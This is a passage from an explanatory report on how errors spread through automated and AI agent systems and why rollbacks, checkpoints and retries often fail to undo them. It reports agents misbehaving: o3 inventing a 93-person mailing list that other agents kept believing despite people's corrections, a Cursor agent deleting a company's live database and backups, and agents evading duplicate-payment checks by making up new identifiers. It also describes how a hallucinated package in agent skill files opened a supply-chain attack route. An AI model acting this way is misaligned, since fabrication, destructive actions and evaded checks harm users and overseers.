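The shares fell by as much as 76% and ended the day 11.2% below the previous close of $12.30. The correction was out an hour before trading resumed, and newspapers covered the episode widely the next day.

Carvalho and colleagues then estimated what the shares would have been worth if the story had never resurfaced, which measures counterfactual undo. They predicted United's share price from the wider stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. After three trading sessions, the shares were still more than two standard deviations below the prediction. They returned to within one standard deviation on the sixth session and matched the prediction on the seventh day.

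The other large American airlines had done nothing, but shares of the four in the study fell 25.6% to 31.8% at their lowest and closed 2.5% to 5.3% down. By the close that day, the five companies together had lost more than $500 million in market value.

The exact number of days is somewhat uncertain, because it comes from one event and the model accounts for only about 40% of the variation in United's returns. The episode also happened a week before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, when investors had other reasons to be nervous. But the result hardly changed when Carvalho and colleagues added a measure of the health of American banks to the model. They also tested several explanations for the slow recovery and found no evidence for any of them.

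The share price recovered, but investors who had sold during the drop did not get their money back. Someone who sold at $3.00 and bought back at $11.25 lost $8.25 a share, and whoever was on the other side of those trades kept the gain.

Automation was only part of the chain. The indexing program presented an old article alongside new ones, and a person then read it and passed it on. The financial firm insisted that Google's copy was dated 8 September 2008, as NPR's Schaper reported, while a Tribune spokesman said the content clearly referred to 2002. Both may have been right. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12, but a reader who trusted the date had little reason to check.

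### When the next program is another agent

An ordinary program handles a wrong value as its code specifies, but an agent may also explain the value, add to it and save it for later. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how this hides errors when long-running agents save summaries of their work. After enough rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given.

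This happened in 2025 in the AI Village, a project in which several agents work towards a shared goal, each with its own computer and memory. Four agents were organising a live event in San Francisco when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four then spent four days looking for the contacts, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed.

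In AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, one of the project's organisers told the agents "categorically" that they had not lost any sign-ups. The organiser's message suggests that one agent had hallucinated the sign-ups and that all the agents had then recorded them in memory. By then, deleting o3's original message would have achieved little, because each agent had its own copy of the claim. Claude Opus 4 eventually "rebuilt" the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. The agents lost several days of work, but nobody outside the project seems to have been harmed.

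In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the security researcher Eriksen traced the spread of a made-up package name to a single change on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 17 October 2025, somebody uploaded 47 AI-written "skills", which are files of instructions for agents. At least two contained an instruction to download and run a package called react-codeshift. No such package existed, and the name looks like a blend of two real ones. By 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction, mostly because people had copied the whole project. One copy was a Japanese translation.

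Correcting the original file would not have changed those copies, so Eriksen registered the name himself and published a harmless placeholder under it. An attacker who registered it first could have published malicious code instead. After an initial burst of downloads by automatic scanners, the package was downloaded one to four times a day. Eriksen attributes these downloads to agents following the instruction, which is plausible, but one cannot tell from a download count who or what requested a file. Eriksen writes for Aikido, a company that sells protection against this kind of attack.

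How often does an error spread like this, and how often does the next agent catch it? Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false claim in groups of cooperating agents and fitted a model of the kind used for epidemics. In each round, an agent that reads a message containing the claim adopts it with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it drops it again with probability δ. A small error grows at first if

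βρ(*A*) > δ

where ρ(*A*) is a measure of how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads the messages of four others, for example, it equals 4. For groups without a central coordinator, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With four connections each, the left side comes to 1.48, which is about 59 times the right side.

The low value of δ matters most for undo. It was 0.025 or less in all four network shapes the researchers tested, so agents that had adopted the claim almost never dropped it. By the end of the runs, between 82% and 100% of agents had adopted it. A correction would have to raise δ, and reverting the first agent's output does not do that. The researchers had more success with a program that traces each claim through the agents' messages and intervenes. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

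These were planted errors in test tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to agents working in a company. Agents also differ in how they respond to an error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents amplify, weaken or correct the errors they receive, and used this to rank arrangements of agents by how badly errors would affect them. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match. Predicting the outcome directly, without these measurements, gave 0.47. An engineer can therefore partly predict how far errors will spread in a fixed group of agents, although the tests covered only three base models, all from the Qwen family.

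### Outages that outlast their cause

Slack's outage was bound to end once the last cached record expired. Other failures can continue indefinitely after engineers have removed the trigger. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls these "metastable failures" and describes them as severe outliers that are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict.

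A retry storm is a simple example, and Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give it with numbers:

1. A service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700.
2. Some background task slows the machines down, and the capacity drops to 600.
3. Requests begin to fail, and the programs that sent them try again. The load doubles to 1,400.
4. The background task ends and the capacity returns to 1,000.
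5. The service still receives 1,400 requests per second, so requests go on failing and programs go on retrying.

The trigger has been undone by step 4, but the service is still failing. The load would have to fall below 1,000 for the service to recover, and the failure keeps it above that. Retries are a standard way to make software more reliable, as Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, and they usually work.

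Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 failures that fitted the pattern, and added one from inside Twitter. The 22 cases came from 11 organisations and included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. The public cases lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days, most commonly between four and ten hours. Retries sustained more than half of them. About 45% of the triggers were either undetected bugs or engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change.

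In more than half of the cases, engineers shed load as part of the remedy, meaning they refused or slowed requests. In three cases they rolled back a configuration change, but each time they also had to do something else, such as restarting servers or changing a policy. These figures don't measure how often rollbacks fail in general, because Huang and colleagues were looking for outages that had continued after their trigger was gone. They also had to judge some cases from incomplete reports.

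The AWS outage of October 2025 shows the same mechanism on a larger scale. DynamoDB's address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers restored it at 2:25 a.m. Cached copies of the wrong answer expired within another 15 minutes. If caches had been the only way the error spread, the problems would have ended by 2:40.

But EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, depended on DynamoDB to track its physical machines. Its management program holds a lease on each machine and has to renew it every few minutes. During the outage the leases ran out. At 2:25 the program began to set up new ones across the region, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 they began limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the management system,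 which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every machine had a lease again.

That created another backlog, this time in the program that sets up network connections for new virtual servers. The servers started, but the program did not catch up until 10:36. Meanwhile, automatic health checks wrongly failed machines that were working and took them out of service. The original fault had lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes. EC2 was not back to normal until 1:50 p.m., 11 hours and 25 minutes after the repair.

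Correcting a wrong value can itself cause an overload. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the whole system can serve 3,000 per second. Emptying the cache would remove a wrong value, but under full load it would also send all 3,000 requests per second to the database, ten times what it can handle. Deleting only the affected entry avoids this, provided somebody knows which entry it is.

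### How fast can effects multiply?

The helmet's wrong status had six direct effects, and some of these would have effects of their own. For instance, a cancelled order triggers a refund, which changes the day's accounts. Such chains can grow quickly, as a rough calculation shows.

Suppose one wrong write triggers three further effects after five minutes, each of these triggers three more after another five minutes, and so on. After *n* steps the number of derived effects is

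3 + 3² + … + 3ⁿ = 3(3ⁿ − 1) / 2

After 15 minutes, or three steps, this comes to 39. After 30 minutes it is 1,092.

The calculation uses invented numbers and assumes that every effect triggers exactly three others, once, after the same delay. It also assumes that all the effects are different and that nothing stops any of them. Small changes to the numbers matter a lot. If each effect kept triggering three more every five minutes, the totals would be 63 and 4,095.

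In this model, rolling back the original write after four minutes prevents all the effects, but doing so after six minutes prevents none, because the write has already triggered its three effects and the rest follow from those. A correction that travels along the same routes at the same speed can't catch up either. If it were sent after ten minutes, it would reach each effect ten minutes after it happened, and by then that effect would have triggered three more. Somebody would have to send the correction by a faster route or shut the routes down.

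Real cascades usually grow much more slowly, and many die out. If each effect triggers *r* others on average, the totals are:

| *r* | After 15 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 1,092 |
| 2 | 14 | 126 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

When *r* is below 1, the expected total never exceeds *r*/(1 − *r*), however long the cascade runs. Anything that lowers *r* therefore helps much more than its effect on a single step suggests.

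Deduplication lowers *r* by having a program ignore a notice that it has already handled. In a real company, many chains also lead back to the same few systems, so a thousand notices may cause only a few dozen distinct changes. Deduplication still lets the first copy of a wrong notice through, but validation can stop it if the error is implausible enough. A program that compared the share price in the United article with the current one would have found a difference of more than tenfold. If deduplication removed a third of the effects at each step and validation removed half of the rest, *r* would fall from 3 to 1, and the total after 30 minutes would fall from 1,092 to 6. But checks can also get in the way of a repair, as in Slack's outage, which got worse because resolvers were validating its records.

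A rate limit caps how many effects can happen in a given time. With a limit of ten every five minutes, the example would produce 52 effects in half an hour. The limit helps only if somebody uses the extra time to find and delete the queued work, which will otherwise run later. It also delays legitimate work. EC2's management system had recovered at 5:28, but many customers still could not start new servers because of the limits that had made the recovery possible. Engineers did not begin to relax those limits until 11:23.

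## What legitimate work can a rollback destroy?

A rollback can also erase legitimate changes made after the mistake. Suppose an agent edits the help page of an online shop at 9:00 and changes the delivery time from 5 days to 15. At 11:00 a colleague adds a 30-day limit to the returns policy on the same page. At noon somebody notices the wrong delivery time and restores the version from 8:59. This corrects the delivery time but deletes the returns limit, and the colleague may not find out until a customer returns something after more than 30 days.

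The colleague's edit is intervening work, and the rollback destroyed it by restoring the whole page. If *S* is the page before the agent touched it, *a* is the agent's change and *c* is the colleague's, then the page at noon is *S* + *a* + *c*. Restoring the old version gives *S*, but the shop wants *S* + *c*, the page it would have had without the agent. The two versions are the same only if nobody else has changed the page.

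On a busy system that soon becomes unlikely. If other people edit the page at random moments, at an average of λ edits per hour, the probability that at least one edit arrives within *t* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

With two edits per hour, the chance that restoring everything will delete somebody's work is 28% after ten minutes, 63% after half an hour and 98% after two hours. Real edits come in bursts, so the true figures would differ, but a long delay before the undo still makes such a loss very likely.

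### Experiments with a second writer

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to later work in files, in Git and in SQLite. In the file tests, an agent tool edited a small text file and a simulated colleague sometimes edited it afterwards. The test program then tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways:

- It restored the whole file from a copy saved before the edit.
- It restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit.
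- It used a three-way merge, which tries to take out the agent's change and keep everything else.

They ran each of the three methods in four situations, on four versions of the file that differed only in character set and line endings, for a total of 48 runs. When there was no later edit, all three methods restored the original file every time. In 12 runs the program could not save a copy first, so it did not apply the agent's edit.

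The methods gave different results once a colleague had edited the file. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all 8 runs. The cautious method kept the colleague's work in all 8, but only because it made no changes, so the agent's mistake stayed too. The three-way merge removed the mistake and kept the later work in the 4 runs where the colleague had edited a different paragraph. In the 4 runs where both had edited the same line, it stopped without changing the file.

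In Git, the agent made a commit (a saved version of a project), and a colleague then made another on top of it. The test program undid the "last" commit by moving the branch back one step, which removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so an attentive person could have recovered the work. When the program first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest, it avoided the error, again by not undoing anything.

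The loss is harder to notice in the SQLite case. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the test program undid the agent's action by deleting the table, which also deleted the colleague's row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the earlier state would have passed.

In another test, the agent changed a value in one row and a colleague later changed a different row. The test program restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there, much as a shop's database might reset a price to $80 only if it is still $8. This removed the mistake and kept the colleague's change, so the database did not match its earlier state.

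| Situation and method | Mistake removed? | Later work kept? | Same as before the agent acted? | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edited later; restore the whole file | Yes | No | Yes | 8 |
| File edited later; restore only if unchanged | No | Yes | No | 8 |
| Different paragraph edited later; three-way merge | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| Same line edited later; three-way merge | No | Yes | No | 4 |
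| Git commit added later; go back one commit | No | Only on disk | No | 2 |
| Database row added later; delete the table | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Different row changed later; conditional reversal | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

Both methods that restored the earlier state destroyed somebody's work, while the two correct methods produced a different state. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking separately that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate changes have survived.

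A rollback can also lose choices that people made before the agent acted. Git lets a user select a version of a file for the next commit and then keep editing the file. When the agent cleared such a selection, selecting the file again picked up the newest edits instead of the version the user had chosen. All the words were still on disk, but Git no longer had a record of which ones the user had considered ready.

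All of these tests were small and synthetic. The Git and SQLite study had 16 situations with two text variants each, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to test particular claims about recovery. Repeating the tests gave identical results, as expected from software that follows fixed rules. The counts show that these failures can happen, but they don't measure how often they happen in an office. The simulated colleague always finished writing before the rollback began, so the tests didn't cover changes that real colleagues may save between the check and the rollback.

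### When an undo covers the wrong agents' work

Coding tools now let several agents work on one project at the same time, so undoing one agent's changes can destroy another agent's work. This reportedly happened in October 2025 in a new version of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. According to the Cursor forum post *In 2.0 undo checkpoint is not agent-independent*, a user had two agents editing different documents, and undoing one agent's changes removed the changes of all the active agents. The user called the editor "unusable". A reply said the problem looked like a critical regression and suggested a newer version.

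*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the key finding for Cursor in a survey of problems in 12 agent frameworks. But it cites the same forum thread, so the evidence is still one user's report and one reply.

Another Cursor user reported the opposite problem in a test version from March 2026. An agent had handed parts of its task to subagents, other agents that it directs. According to *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, returning to an earlier checkpoint reverted only the main agent's edits, and the user had to reverse the rest by hand. This leaves a project in a mixture of old and new that may never have existed before, as Slack's rollback did with its address records.

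Undo can also destroy work in a single file. In Cursor, it could delete a whole file that an agent had created, even if the user had since edited the file for an hour and expected to remove only the last edit. A reply to *Undo deletes file created by Agent after multiple edits* confirmed that this was a known bug and advised users to restore a checkpoint instead, which is a broader kind of rollback. According to *Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, Google's coding tool Antigravity offered to delete the files that later steps had created or modified when a user tried to restore an earlier point in a conversation.

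These bug reports show that "undo the agent's changes" is ambiguous, although they don't measure how many people lost work. The phrase might mean undoing the last edit, everything one agent did, everything that agent and its subagents did, or everything since a certain time. A tool that saves only the state of the project at each checkpoint can reliably do only the last of these. The others also require a record of who made each change.

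### What an old backup lacks

A backup doesn't include anything people did after it was made. Railway, a company that hosts databases, advises customers to practise restoring a backup and record how long it took and how old the backup was, which engineers call the recovery point. The backup's age limits how much work a restoration can destroy. If a database takes 100 bookings a day, restoring a week-old backup can lose about 700 bookings.

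In April 2026, PocketOS, a Railway customer that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms, had to rely on a three-month-old backup. A Cursor agent had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it, as founder Jer Crane described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The older backup had none of the reservations or new customers from the three months since it was made, according to a statement by Crane quoted in Mallett (2026), *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*.

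Crane spent two days trying to fill the gap from recent transaction statements, according to PC Gamer. Such statements can help because they lie outside the recovery boundary, so the deletion cannot affect them. But a payment record probably wouldn't show which car a customer had booked or when they planned to collect it.

Mallett reported that PocketOS recovered its data two days after the deletion, so the three months of work were not permanently lost. But if the rental firms had entered new bookings into the old copy in the meantime, simply replacing that copy with the recovered database would have erased those bookings.

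### Keeping two sets of changes

In October 2018, GitHub ended up with two conflicting copies of its data. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work cut the connection to its main data centre, on the US East Coast, for 43 seconds. The software that manages GitHub's databases then sent new changes to the West Coast instead. The East Coast databases had already accepted several seconds of changes that they had not yet copied across, so when the connection returned, the databases on each coast held work that the other's lacked.

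By the time engineers understood this, the West Coast copy had been accepting changes for nearly 40 minutes. Going back to the East Coast copy would have restored normal service fastest, but it would have erased the changes made in those 40 minutes. GitHub kept the West Coast copy, saved a log of the missing East Coast changes and rebuilt its databases using both.

GitHub's applications were still on the East Coast and could not handle sending every change across the country, so many users could not use the site. Engineers spent hours loading several terabytes from backups, then had to wait for dozens of database copies to catch up. They also paused webhooks, and by the next afternoon over five million notifications were waiting. About 200,000 of these had expired, and the system dropped them before engineers realized. GitHub was fully back to normal after 24 hours and 11 minutes.

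GitHub still had not finished sorting out the several seconds of East Coast changes when it published its account the following week. One of the busiest groups of databases had 954 such changes. GitHub was working out which it could restore automatically and which required contacting users.

Some users had already redone their lost changes before anyone restored them. A user whose comment had vanished, for instance, might have typed it again, so restoring the original would create a duplicate. Even a complete log of the lost work is therefore not enough to decide what to put back.

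GitHub reported that it ultimately lost no user data. It had accepted a longer outage to achieve this. An organisation that needs its systems back within minutes, such as a hospital, might reasonably prefer to lose a few seconds of changes.

### Removing one change with a three-way merge

Selective undo means removing a mistake and leaving other people's work in place. For text, the usual tool is a three-way merge. To undo an edit, it compares three versions of each line:

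- *o*, the line before the agent's edit
- *a*, the line just after the agent's edit
- *n*, the line as it is now

If the current line *n* matches the agent's version *a*, nobody has changed the line since the agent, so the merge restores the original *o*. If *o* = *a*, the agent never changed the line, so the merge keeps *n*. If all three differ, the agent and somebody else both changed the line, and a person has to choose.

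On the shop's help page, the delivery line hasn't changed since the agent's edit, so it goes back to 5 days. The agent never touched the returns line, so the 30-day limit stays. But if the colleague had also changed "15 days" to "15 working days", the merge would have to stop, because there would be no way to tell whether the colleague had checked the number or only improved the wording.

A merge can also go ahead when it should stop. If the colleague had written in another paragraph that customers should order Christmas presents by 9 December because delivery takes 15 days, the merge would restore the 5 days and keep that sentence. It would report no conflict, because no line has two competing edits, and the page would contradict itself. The colleague wrote the sentence in good faith, based on the agent's mistake. Whether to keep it depends on what the colleague had read, which the page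 doesn't record.

### Tracing who read the bad data

A database can record what each transaction read. The computer scientists Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu published a method in 2002 that uses such records to repair a database after an attack. It works just as well for an agent's mistake. Suppose an agent gives a lamp the wrong price, and four other transactions follow:

| Order | Transaction | What it read | Affected by the mistake? |
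|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent changes the lamp's price from $80 to $8 | | This is the mistake |
| 2 | A clerk corrects a customer's address | The old address | No |
| 3 | A customer orders two lamps for $16 | The lamp's price | Yes |
| 4 | The loyalty scheme gives the customer 16 points | The order total | Yes, through the order |
| 5 | A clerk adds a kettle to the catalogue | | No |

Restoring the database to its state before transaction 1 would lose the address and the kettle. Correcting only the price would leave a wrong order total and the wrong number of points. Tracing finds the set that needs attention:

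1. Start with the bad transaction.
2. Add every transaction that read a value last written by a transaction already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to add.

Here the set is transactions 1, 3 and 4, and the database reverses only those. If a manager had set the price to $75 before the order, without using the old price, the chain would have ended there, because later customers would have read the manager's value.

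Tracing can find every order placed at the wrong price, but a person at the shop has to decide whether to honour that price. The customer did nothing wrong. Cancelling the order breaks a promise, and running it again at the correct price would charge $160 to someone who agreed to pay $16.

Tracing also misses whatever people read outside the database. If the manager sees in a printed report that the lamps are selling well and orders 500 more, the database has no record that the purchase depended on the wrong price. The method also needs a log of reads, which somebody has to set up before the mistake happens. Databases ordinarily log only writes, which is enough to recover from a crash.

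Tracing sometimes marks more work for removal than necessary. Suppose a warehouse has 40 lamps and the agent wrongly adds 100 to the count. A real delivery then adds 20, which makes 160. The delivery transaction read the wrong count, so tracing would mark it too. But additions give the same result in any order, so the database can subtract the agent's 100 and keep the delivery, which leaves the correct count of 60. *Rewriting histories*, a paper from 2000 on the same problem, uses similar reordering and saves more good transactions than tracing alone.

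Repairs also take time. The traditional alternative to tracing is to return to a sound state and rerun every good transaction. Rhujittawiwat, Ravan and colleagues criticised this approach in 2021 because nobody can use the database until the work is finished. Tracing reduces the work, but still has to redo the legitimate transactions that depended on bad ones. In *Defensive Execution of Transactional Processes against Attacks*, Yu, Zang and Liu warn that this can slow a system so much that attackers could use the repair to disable it.

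### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, took another approach and built it for an email server. They wanted to help the people who run such servers recover from mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter. Their system works in three steps:

1. Rewind the whole server to a saved state from before the mistake.
2. Repair the fault, for example by correcting the filter.
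3. Replay everything that users and incoming mail had asked the server to do since then.

The log records what people asked for, not what the server did in response. If the filter wrongly deleted a message to Maria at 10:00, replaying a log of the server's changes would delete it again, but replaying a record of the message's arrival would let the repaired server deliver it. The system has to record each request before it reaches the server, because a faulty server may keep no trace of mail it wrongly rejected.

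The system's overhead was moderate even on the computers of 2003. It added between 62 and 484 milliseconds to a typical session, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of logs for 10,000 users. During a repair, rewinding the server for 10,000 users took nearly ten minutes, although Brown and Patterson thought better access to the storage hardware could cut this to about eight seconds. Replay ran only about 1.3 times as fast as mail and requests had originally arrived at peak times, so half an hour of peak traffic would take roughly 23 minutes to replay. Meanwhile, new mail had to wait, and users could read their mailboxes but not change them. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether the system helped real operators.

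Replay cannot safely repeat everything, because people adapt to what they see. Brown and Patterson give the example of a user who tries to create a mail folder, learns that the name isn't allowed and picks another. If the repaired server accepts the first name, replaying that request would create a folder the user no longer wants. So the system does not replay requests that it has already reported to the user as failed.

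The same rule applies to mail that the server rejected. Once the sender has received a final failure notice, the system must not deliver the message during replay, because the sender may have telephoned instead or sent the message again. Brown and Patterson therefore delay the final notice, typically by four hours, and tell the sender at once that the server will keep trying. An operator who corrects the fault within that time can still deliver the mail.

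Some later requests depend on something the repair changed. Suppose Maria read a message at 10:05 and deleted it because of what it said, and the repair then changes its text. Her decision may no longer make sense, but the server has no record of why she made it. The system cancels the deletion, tells her what happened and lets her decide again. It does this mainly for requests that delete or overwrite something, since keeping an unwanted message does less harm than losing one she needs.

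## What goes wrong when the agent itself is rolled back?

The rollbacks described so far restored a page, a database or a server. Many tools can also roll back the agent, by returning its conversation or its working files to an earlier point so it can try again. This helps when an agent has crashed or spent an hour on the wrong approach. But the agent may have no record of what it did after that point, while the effects of those actions are still there.

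### What a checkpoint saves

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save checkpoints of agents and tested five of them. The five differ in what they restore:

| System | What a checkpoint saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and CrewAI, toolkits for building agents | Messages, progress and intermediate results | Working files and running programs |
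| Hermes and Cline, agents that edit files and run commands | Project files, which the user can restore with some or all of the conversation | Running programs and files outside the project |
| E2B, a service that gives an agent its own machine in the cloud | All files and memory on that machine, including running programs | Any part of the agent that runs elsewhere |

None of them saves the outside world, not even E2B, which copies a whole machine.

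The coding agent Claude Code lets a user restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring the code undoes changes the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made by running shell commands, and usually not edits by its subagents. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a rewind restores the data belonging to one session but not data that several sessions share, according to ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents*. The developer has to handle any outside systems. ADK keeps the undone requests in a log but leaves them out of what it sends the model, so the model "effectively forgets" them.

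Cline's *Checkpoints* tells users they can let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing every change, because the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". That is reasonable for an edit to a file that nobody else has used. But Cline also runs commands that can send an email or publish a program, and restoring the project files afterwards does not reverse either action.

### A state that never existed

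Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its freelancers. At 9:00 the software that runs the agent saves its conversation. At 9:10 the agent adds two missing hours to Bob's row in a spreadsheet, and at 9:20 it pays him $500. At 9:25 it crashes, and the software restores the conversation saved at 9:00.

The agent now has a conversation from 9:00, a spreadsheet from 9:10 and a bank account that already shows the payment. These three never existed together before the crash. Wu and colleagues describe such a recovered configuration in general terms, which one can write as

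*X* = (*s*, ρ, *W*)

Here *s* is the saved state of everything inside the recovery boundary. ρ is the state of the agent's other parts after the rollback, which may be newer than the checkpoint, or older if a part had to restart from scratch. *W* is the state of the outside world at the time of the rollback. Each part can be correct on its own and still be inconsistent with the others, as with Slack's address records.

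Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which this can go wrong, and all of them could happen to the firm:

- The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's own state. The spreadsheet still has Bob's two extra hours, but the restored conversation does not mention them, so the agent may add them again.
- The restored parts come from different moments. If a tool restores the old spreadsheet but keeps the newer conversation, the agent will pay Bob for too few hours because it has a record of having corrected them.
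- The outside world has changed since the checkpoint. Bob switched banks at 9:15, but the saved conversation contains his old account number.
- The agent does something different the second time. It checks a random sample of time sheets and finds an error, but after the rollback it picks a different sample and misses it.
- The agent has no record of an effect outside the recovery boundary. It pays Bob again.

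### How often do these failures occur?

Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems, 1,735 runs in total. Most of the tasks involved files, databases or a simulated household. After each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and, where necessary, repeated the steps that followed it. They counted a failure if it affected something that could change the task's outcome. A single run could have several kinds of failure.

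| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the agent's state missing | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Parts from different moments | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 (28.2%) |
| Outside world has changed | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 (11.4%) |
| Different result the second time | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 (67.7%) |
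| No record of an outside effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 (2.3%) |

E2B avoided the first two failures because it saves files and memory together. But saving more did not always help. Unlike LangGraph and CrewAI, Hermes and Cline save project files, but they can restore those files without restoring the whole conversation to the same point. This caused a mismatch between files and conversation in about 70% of their runs.

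These figures don't mean that two-thirds of real recoveries end badly. Wu and colleagues restored agents that had already finished their tasks, and a different result the second time may be as good as the first. The 2.3% in the last row is also a poor guide to agents that pay bills or send emails, because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

Wu and colleagues also found 1,357 phrases in the runs whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them. The most common was "now", with 222 uses. If a checkpoint from Monday contains the instruction to pay every invoice due by now, an agent restored on Friday will also pay the invoices that came due in the four days since. Saving the actual date instead of "now" would prevent this.

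Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured the harm left by naturally occurring faults. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, in which an agent's own code had failed after making some of its changes. The agents kept their conversations, so they had more information than a restored agent would. Even so, 30 of 143 recoveries left harm that lasted until the end of the run. Twenty of these repeated something the agent had already done, four deleted user data, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

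After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimated that 24.6% of such recoveries leave harm (95% confidence interval, 15.6% to 34.4%). Almost all of the cases came from a shopping app, and more than half came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b. Few involved models from 2026, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

### How Bob gets paid twice

Zheng and colleagues tested the most costly of these failures, a repeated payment. It can happen even when the bank checks for duplicates:

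1. The software running the agent saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a random reference number and asks the bank to transfer $500 to Bob. The transfer succeeds.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm that Bob received the money. The service sends a garbled reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.
5. The agent has no record of paying Bob, so it makes up a new reference number and asks for the transfer again.
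6. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that number and sends another $500.

Bob now has $1,000. Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records because it has its own reference number.

In the experiment, which used a simulated bank and the model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code, all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment. None of the 10 trials without a restored checkpoint produced one, so the duplicates were not due to a general tendency of the model to pay people twice. With only 10 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the duplicate rate would run from about 69% to 100%. The scenario also put the crash at the worst possible moment, so a firm cannot use the result to estimate how often to expect a duplicate.

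Zheng and colleagues also collected user reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build and run agents. They found problems with repeated or leftover effects in all 12, and none guaranteed that each action would happen exactly once. In LangGraph, tools ran again when an agent resumed, and a maintainer acknowledged that this was hard to fix. CrewAI users reported that emails had gone out twice, and users of n8n, a workflow automation tool, reported repeated charges.

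For two of the frameworks, OpenHands and Vercel AI, the survey's evidence is only one issue each. Some of the problems also don't involve a rollback. In Claude Code, for example, a tool ran twice after the user had approved it. The survey is good evidence that the problem is widespread, but it does not measure how often it happens.

According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, an interrupted step restarts from the beginning, so developers have to make its side effects safe to repeat.

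### Why idempotency keys can fail

Senders usually make a request safe to repeat by attaching an identifier called an idempotency key. If the service receives the same key twice, it returns the first result instead of acting again. Bob's reference number was meant to work this way.

A programmer can make an ordinary program save the key before it sends the request. After a crash, the program reads the saved key and resends the same request. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, similarly advises developers to design workflows so that repeating a step gives the same result.

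After a restoration, an agent writes its request again from scratch. Zheng and colleagues note that even at a model's most predictable setting, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change its output. An ordinary program that creates a random reference number after the checkpoint would also produce a different one when restored. But a programmer can fix this once in the code, whereas an agent that makes up its own reference numbers can repeat the mistake in any task.

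Reusing the original key can also cause problems. Stripe, a payment company, compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if the details differ. If the agent reuses the key but changes "March invoice" to "Invoice for March" in the description, Bob will not be paid twice, but the agent will have to handle an error. When Trofimov and Novikov's agent met three such conflicts over work it had already done, it got around all of them by making up new identifiers. Stripe may also delete keys once they are 24 hours old, so if somebody restores an agent on Monday to a point before Friday's payment, the original key may not prevent a second payment.

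Agents handle keys much better when they still have their memory. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 trials in which agents running on nine models dealt with faults such as lost replies. In a comparison of four of the models, letting every action that changes something carry a key cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In 432 cases an agent repeated a delayed request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. When the first request had no key, 68% of the repeats produced one.

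This suggests that the keys work and that the rollback causes the trouble by removing the agent's copy of them. However, some evidence on agents that keep their memory is less favourable. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, Trofimov and Novikov found that identifiers chosen by the agent did not detectably reduce harm. They also cite an experiment in which agents made up new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries from deliberately caused crashes.

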